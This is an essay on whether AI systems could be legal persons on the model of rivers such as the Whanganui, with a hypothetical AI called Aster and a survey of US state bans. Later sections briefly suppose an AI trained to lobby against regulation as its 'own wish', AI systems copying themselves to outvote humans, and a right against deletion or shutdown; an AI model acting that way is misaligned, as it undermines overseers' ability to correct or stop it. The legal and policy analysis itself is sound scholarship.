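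The burglar has already committed a crime against the owner, who can claim for the stolen charger. If she lost more than the price of the charger, a legislature could increase the penalty or let her recover damages for distress. Under Stone's conditions, Fi-Do would have its own right if a guardian could sue on its behalf, the court counted its loss of power as an injury, and the damages went towards its repair. But a new charger would fix everything that happened to Fi-Do, and the owner has good reason to buy one. The benefits mentioned in the example go to people and live animals.

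A second example is harder for ordinary law to address. The owner of Pat, a humanoid sex robot, hits it across the face on a subway train, and some of the horrified passengers mistake it for a human being. Because the owner is the offender, a claim for property damage would not help. Gellers suggests that legal personhood for Pat might strengthen norms against domestic violence. A ban on hitting humanoid robots in public might also strengthen those norms, without making Pat a legal person.

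A thing's usefulness to people can still be a reason to give it rights, as in Stone's plankton example. A guardian is worth having when nobody else will act, as is often the case with rivers. Supporters of rights for robots would have to show that nobody else will act for robots either, and that a guardian would do better than an ordinary prohibition, but the examples of Fi-Do and Pat do not show this.

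### Weak points in the legal argument

Gellers's step from rivers to artefacts depends on the Indian rulings, but India's Supreme Court stayed the Ganges ruling. Gellers writes in an endnote that the court "overturned" it, which is an overstatement because a stay only suspends a ruling. Still, a suspended ruling is poor support for a conclusion that he says the Indian cases "unequivocally" justify. The glaciers ruling used the same account of juristic persons, so it is open to the same objections.

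The older Indian law that treats idols and the Sikh scripture as legal persons is still in force. Idols and books are artefacts, so they are closer precedents for a robot than any river is. The claim that Indian law could recognise an artificial thing as a legal person is therefore still sound, but the rights of nature add little support for it.

It is also unclear whether a test without thresholds can exclude anything. Gellers describes the framework and the ethic as "menus, not quadratic equations", and two judges could use the same menu to reach opposite results without either making a mistake. Courts often reject claims under other open-ended tests, such as the best interests of a child, but in those cases they have a narrow question to answer and earlier decisions to guide them.

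The utility test could exclude some objects. A thermostat would fail if nobody could think of a benefit from making it a legal person. To work properly, though, the test would also have to count harms, such as a manufacturer using its robot's separate legal personality to avoid a claim. The discussion of Fi-Do lists only benefits, and on that basis almost any well-loved product might pass.

Gellers also objects that a test based on sentience alone would lead to the "most obvious conclusion" that robot pets do not qualify. A defender of the test would accept that conclusion as correct.

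### Critics and replies

Mamak (2021), a legal scholar, reviewed Gellers's book in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Mamak discusses the book under environmental ethics, separately from the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, who base a robot's moral status on its relations with humans rather than its inner properties. Mamak notes that environmental ethics overlaps with other approaches, and Gellers names both philosophers as allies.

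The sharpest criticism targets this relational approach. *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), an article published by Eindhoven University of Technology, calls proposals to abandon the usual conditions for moral status "ultimately unmotivated" and finds their consequences highly problematic. It accepts that uncertainty about the moral status of others is a real difficulty. The criticism weakens claims about moral status more than it weakens the legal argument, since a legislature can create a company without any theory of moral status.

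In *Debunking Robot Rights*, Van Dijk attacks the legal argument more directly, arguing that the best analogy for robot rights is the rights of corporations, which have harmed American elections, workers and consumers. Van Dijk concludes that the debate should be about limits on machines. The objection is a serious problem for an argument from societal need, because companies are among that argument's main examples of useful legal persons. It is not conclusive, since a legislature could give a robot far fewer rights than a company has, but it shows why the possible harms have to be considered.

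Gellers has defended the book in online comments. He called the search for the mental property that qualifies something for rights "a Sisyphean task" and the relational approach "less controversial", though the response to it suggests otherwise. He also rejected the objection that thinking about rights doesn't help in deciding which machines to build. He replied that knowing what would qualify a robot for rights could help designers avoid building one that qualifies. He expects roboticists to pursue maximally human-like machines anyway, unless governments stop them. A government worried about such machines could restrict their design instead of giving them rights.

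Gellers argued that robots can already have legal rights, pointing to American laws that give delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. These laws are weak evidence by Stone's standard. Permission to use the pavement is valuable to the company that operates the robot, but it does not mean that a court would hear a claim for the robot's own benefit.

Gellers's more recent statements are bolder. According to an undated TEDxJacksonville summary of one of his talks, he presents rights for non-humans, both biological and artificial, as the next stage in a history that began with marginalised human groups, and suggests that extending them may be essential to "our collective survival". His book's argument for granting legal status where it is useful does not establish these stronger claims.

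### Other writers who use the precedent

Other writers on AI mostly use rivers to show that legal personhood is flexible. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima et al., 2020), an early survey, cites Ecuador and the Whanganui River as evidence that there are no agreed conditions for becoming a legal person, and notes that people often assume there are. It also describes the river as having rights and duties similar to those of "the tribe that owns it". This is wrong, because the Act did not make Whanganui Iwi the river's owner. The mistake does not affect the paper's general point, but it leaves out what was distinctive about the settlement.

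*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) makes a narrower suggestion. Some countries have given natural objects limited personhood so that human guardians can protect them, and the same logic "could apply" to social robots, meaning embodied machines that arouse moral concern. This would cover Fi-Do but not a program that approves loans, however capable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives a less favourable reading of personhood for natural objects, describing the legal person in such cases as a governing body of human beings.

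Sentience remains part of the debate despite the precedent. *Should Robots Have Standing?*, an editorial introducing a collection of essays on social robots, echoes Stone's title but calls the ability to suffer or feel pleasure the standard benchmark for both moral and legal standing. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* finds that writers often present rights for AI as the next step after animals, rivers and idols, in a story about the law correcting its past exclusions. That story fits the claim that robots deserve respect, but it has little to do with why lawmakers created companies, which was for practical reasons. Arguments for robot rights often switch between these two kinds of justification.

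Public opinion matters to any argument from societal need, and one survey suggests that sympathy for nature does not easily extend to machines. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, about 54% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that the environment includes at least some persons. Only 33% said the same of sentient AI, the lowest figure for any group in the survey. Because the question stipulated that the AI was sentient, this result supports the view that people do not treat sentience as decisive. The survey dates from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and opinions may have changed since.

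## Applying the river model to an AI system

Suppose a legislature copied New Zealand's Whanganui Act for a single AI system, an imaginary one called Aster. Aster answers questions, writes software and makes payments for its users, and the company that built it sells access to it. Assume that Aster feels nothing, since the river precedent matters most in that case.

| Part of the statute | Whanganui River | Aster | Main difficulty |
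|---|---|---|---|
| What the legal person is | The river, from the mountains to the sea | A stored model, a running copy or a product | Developers copy and update AI systems |
| What the guardians protect | The river's health and well-being | A condition the legislature chooses | Aster has no natural state |
| Who nominates the guardians | The river's iwi and a minister | A minister and perhaps the developer | The developer has a commercial stake |
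| Who pays for harm | The river, with exemptions | Aster, its developer or both | The developer may escape liability |

### What the legal person would be

The statute would begin by declaring Aster a legal person. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard argue that this would misread the river laws. In their view, the legal person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river remains an object. They point out that if a legislature abolished the legal person, the river would still exist.

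The wording of the Whanganui Act suggests that the river itself is the legal person. Parliament defined Te Awa Tupua as the river, made it a legal person, and put the guardians in a separate office. Repealing the Act would end the river's legal status but not the river, so the possibility of repeal does not prove that the legal person is something separate from the river.

Their account is more convincing as a description of how the status works. A river can sue or own land only because the law has appointed people to do so for it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard see no harm in calling the river a person if this respects the beliefs of the people concerned. But they give three reasons for thinking the model would fail for advanced AI systems.

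One difficulty in applying the river model to an AI system has been called the non-identity problem. A man who owns an art supply business is separate from it, so a court can dissolve the business without dissolving him. He can direct the business because he was already a person. If the legislature set up an organisation in Aster's name, the Aster software would still be an object with no right to control that organisation. This may not matter if the aim is to give victims someone to sue, but it does if the aim is to bring an AI system into human society. The second aim does not arise for rivers, because nobody wants to marry them or free them from slavery.

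The derogability problem is that the state can withdraw a juristic person's rights. Courts can dissolve a company, or ignore its separate status and hold its owners liable, whereas nobody may lawfully take away a human's freedom from slavery. The "wrong rights" problem is that juristic persons lack some rights, such as the right to vote. If companies could vote, the people who controlled them would have extra votes.

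These two problems are serious for anyone who wants Aster to have the same legal protections as a human. A legislature with a narrower aim might prefer a status it could withdraw if the experiment went badly.

The statute must also specify what "Aster" refers to. The developer stores the model as a file of numbers, called weights, and runs many copies at once, sometimes spreading a single copy across computers in different cities. If the legal person is the file, an update might end one person and create another. If it is each running copy, thousands of persons might begin and cease to exist in an hour. If it is the product, the person could survive the replacement of all its software.

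The Whanganui's water is always changing too, and Parliament dealt with this by defining the river geographically. Lawmakers could also choose how to define Aster, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard count this freedom as an advantage of juristic personhood. But Aster, unlike a river, could be copied. If the developer made a second Aster, the statute would have to specify which one owned the money and whether the copy was liable for what the original had done.

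### What would count as harm

Aster's guardians would need to know what to protect. Stone later proposed that the law should specify the condition to preserve, and a legislature could draft such a law for Aster. It could require the developer to keep a stored copy, to keep Aster running or to leave its behaviour unchanged. The choice would determine what the developer may do. It could retire Aster from sale and still keep a stored copy, but fixing a security flaw might breach a duty to leave Aster's behaviour unchanged.

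The choice would be harder to justify for Aster. Ecuador's Constitutional Court could judge harm to the Los Cedros forest by its ability to renew itself, which it had before any miners arrived. Aster has never existed apart from its developer's decisions, so it has no undisturbed state to return to. Whether retraining damages Aster or maintains it depends on what people want it for.

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) explains that the orthodox theory treats anything with legal rights or duties as a legal person. The legal theorist Visa Kurki's "bundle theory" instead treats personhood as a cluster of particular rights and burdens, such as fundamental rights and liability for harm. On this approach, asking whether nature can hold rights is too general, and it is better to ask which parts of the bundle a river could have. A river can own land through its guardians but has no use for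 freedom of speech. Aster could own money and answer claims in court without having a right not to be deleted.

A right not to be deleted is the hardest part to defend for something that feels nothing. On one common view, a right protects an interest of its holder. Deleting Aster might harm the people who rely on it, but the legislature could give those people a claim of their own. Under Gellers's utility test, benefits to people could justify a right for Aster, but any damages would still compensate Aster for a loss that mattered only to others.

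Even if Aster could feel, personhood would not be the only way to protect it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard note that animal welfare laws protect creatures that the law classifies as objects. A legislature worried about suffering in AI systems could ban cruel treatment without changing their legal status.

### Who would speak for Aster

The rule that a minister nominates one of the guardians would be easy to copy, but finding a substitute for the iwi would be much harder. The iwi help to choose who speaks for the river because of their long relationship with it, and no community has a comparable relationship with Aster.

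The developer knows Aster best, but it earns money by selling access, saves money by retiring old models and might be the defendant in any claim Aster brought. The officials the Indian judges appointed for the Ganges had a similar conflict of interest. A court or regulator could choose both guardians instead, but the guardians would still depend on the developer for technical information.

Unlike a river, Aster can state what it wants. A statute might require the guardians to listen to its requests, or even to comply with them. Alexander, Simon and Pinard counter that, in the eyes of the law, an object cannot speak. In a Florida case over harm from a chatbot, the plaintiff blamed the company, Character.AI, which implied that the user was responsible. Neither side treated the chatbot as the responsible speaker.

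A more practical worry is that the developer's training affects what Aster asks for. The developer could train Aster to oppose regulation and present that opposition as Aster's own wish. Guardians who simply did as Aster asked would then be serving the developer.

### Who would pay for harm

A river has no designer to blame when it floods a farm, so the law has to decide who pays for the damage from a natural event. The Uttarakhand government had this worry about the Ganges. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, however, there is a developer who might have tested the agent better and a user who put it to work.

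Personhood could help both of them avoid paying. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman considers a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, but a car that owned nothing could not compensate the victim. If Aster had $2 million, caused $50 million of damage and were solely liable, its victims would be left with $48 million in uncompensated losses.

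Companies can run out of money too, but Chesterman points out that they are groups of people, and a court can trace their decisions to those people. He would rather require developers to keep their code traceable, oversee their systems strictly and set money aside for possible harms. The law already allows software to make trades without being a legal person, and attributes its errors to whoever uses it.

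A legislature could keep the developer fully liable alongside Aster. Personhood would then add little for the victims, unless it also made Aster behave better. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which Alexander co-wrote, suggests that it might. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these resources could give it a reason to obey the law even if it cannot feel fear. The article concedes that the overall effect on AI behaviour is unclear. The river precedent cannot help here, because a river cannot change its behaviour in response to a fine.

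### American refusals

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none should do so at present. In the United States, attempts to win legal status for nature have mostly met resistance, and several states have now ruled it out for nature and AI together.

In 2017 a lawyer sued the state of Colorado in the name of the Colorado River ecosystem. The state's attorney general asked the court to dismiss the case and threatened to seek sanctions against the lawyer, who withdrew the suit before a judge ruled on whether a river can sue. The case is therefore evidence of official hostility to river personhood, but not a precedent against it.

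In 2019, voters in Toledo, Ohio, approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake a right to exist and flourish and allowed residents to enforce it. A farming business challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal judge struck it down as too vague because people could not tell which conduct would violate the lake's rights. A statute that merely protected Aster's "well-being" could fail for the same reason. Ohio's legislature had meanwhile acted against such local laws, as did Florida and Idaho, according to Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*.

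#### Laws against personhood for nature and AI

In 2022, Idaho passed the first state law against personhood for both nature and AI. Liebman reports that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars personhood for "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The law protects the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho recognised before July 2022.

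North Dakota followed in 2023 with a weaker law. The original bill would have denied personhood even to companies and government bodies. The version that passed, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, defines "person" to include organisations but exclude environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects. Liebman notes that this is a rule for interpreting the state's statutes and does not prohibit a grant of personhood.

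Utah's H.B. 249 of 2024 was a response to a campaign for the rights of the Great Salt Lake. The state was also facing a lawsuit from environmental groups over the lake's decline. KPCW's *Lawmakers looking to close the door on legal personhood* (2024) reported that the sponsor, Walt Brooks, objected to treating a lake as "actually a human person". But companies are juristic persons without being human. Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* reported that the House passed the bill by 58 votes to 11.

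The Utah law would bar personhood for Aster whichever kind its supporters chose. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of either an individual or any other person. It prohibits courts, agencies, local governments and the Legislature from granting personhood to AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather and much else. A later Legislature could repeal the law, so the ban mainly restricts the other bodies. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

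The Utah law may have a large gap if Alexander, Simon and Pinard are right about rivers. It bars personhood "in" a lake or an AI system, but on their view the legal person would be a human organisation associated with the lake. Utah could apparently still create an organisation to own property and sue for the lake's benefit, without calling the lake a person.

#### Newer proposals

Tennessee has since become the fourth state to ban AI personhood, and legislators in 12 states have introduced bills on the subject since 2022, AI Frontiers reports. AI was almost an afterthought in Idaho, but it is the main target of the newer bills. Many of these bills have nearly identical wording and have met almost no organised opposition, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of a report on them. The sponsors' motives include religious belief, child safety and fear that companies will blame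 their products for harm. In September 2026, Kentucky Democratic legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law under which AI could not be treated as a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also declare AI systems "non-sentient", which is unnecessary for denying them personhood. If a legislature can make a river a legal person without evidence that the river is sentient, it can refuse to do the same for an AI system without deciding whether the system is sentient. The declaration could also do harm if it were false and discouraged lawmakers from passing laws to protect AI welfare.

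Other governments are considering a move in the opposite direction. According to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June 2026. The four state bans do not address whether an AI system may run a company, so an agent could use a company's legal powers without becoming a legal person itself.

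### Whether any AI system should be a person

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre oppose both kinds of personhood for AI. Hoel has written widely on consciousness, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They argue that natural personhood requires a single, lasting subject whose experiences can be strongly good or bad. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, given how they are built. They add that even a conscious system might not qualify, because today's AI increasingly operates as a swarm of agents and has no single enduring self. On this argument, the difficulty of saying which copy is Aster is a reason to deny it natural personhood.

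Another objection to juristic personhood for AI is that it would take power away from people. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel warns that AI systems could outvote humanity by copying themselves. This is a poor objection to the river model, since rivers and companies can be legal persons but cannot vote. Hoel's point about money is stronger. American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI system in charge of a company could too.

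Hoel and Aguirre also expect limited rights to grow, partly because AI systems can argue for more. The Whanganui's rights have stayed within the limits Parliament set, but a river cannot lobby for itself. A narrowly written statute for Aster would therefore be more likely to be expanded than the Whanganui statute it copied. Hoel and Aguirre would require human control of AI systems, registration, and records of AI decisions that a court could read. They also want developers to use designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

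Alexander, Simon and Pinard agree that current systems should remain objects, but tentatively favour natural personhood for some future ones. A government would recognise each qualifying system and issue it with something like an "existence certificate", much as it registers a birth. The system would hold fundamental rights itself, rather than through an organisation acting on its behalf.

Their reason is legal coherence, meaning that different parts of the law should fit together. Suppose a country let people marry robots but still classed robots as objects. A robot could not legally consent to the marriage, pay tax or have parental rights over an adopted child. They also treat Roman slavery as a warning. Slaves came to run businesses for their owners, but under early Roman law nobody could sue them over the results.

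This argument depends on large numbers of people wanting to treat robots as spouses, heirs or colleagues. Even then, a legislature could prevent the problem. AI Frontiers proposes a ban on marriages between humans and AI as a better response than a ban on all AI personhood.

Natural personhood also raises a more serious question of control than a river's status does. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that a right to continued existence would still let the authorities suspend a dangerous system, provided they stored the weights and state needed to restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They add that a system with rights might resist less, but this is speculative. An indefinite suspension would also be hard to distinguish from deletion.

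The two camps treat natural and juristic personhood as sharply different. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) instead treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart to solve particular problems. In the Whanganui Act, Parliament gave the river part of its bed but not its water. This seems to support the bundle view, but lawmakers have always been free to choose a juristic person's rights, so the Act does not show that they can combine such rights with the permanent rights of a human being.

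Alexander, Simon and Pinard do not base their case on sentience, but they bring it in when they consider which AI systems would qualify. They leave the tests to legislatures and courts, and suggest starting from the widely shared view that a being is a person if it is sentient and can act for moral reasons. They compare the task to writing the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose drafters settled on a workable definition despite deep disagreement. Officials applying such a definition to AI would still need evidence about what a system can feel. New Zealand's Parliament needed no such evidence to make the Whanganui River a legal person.
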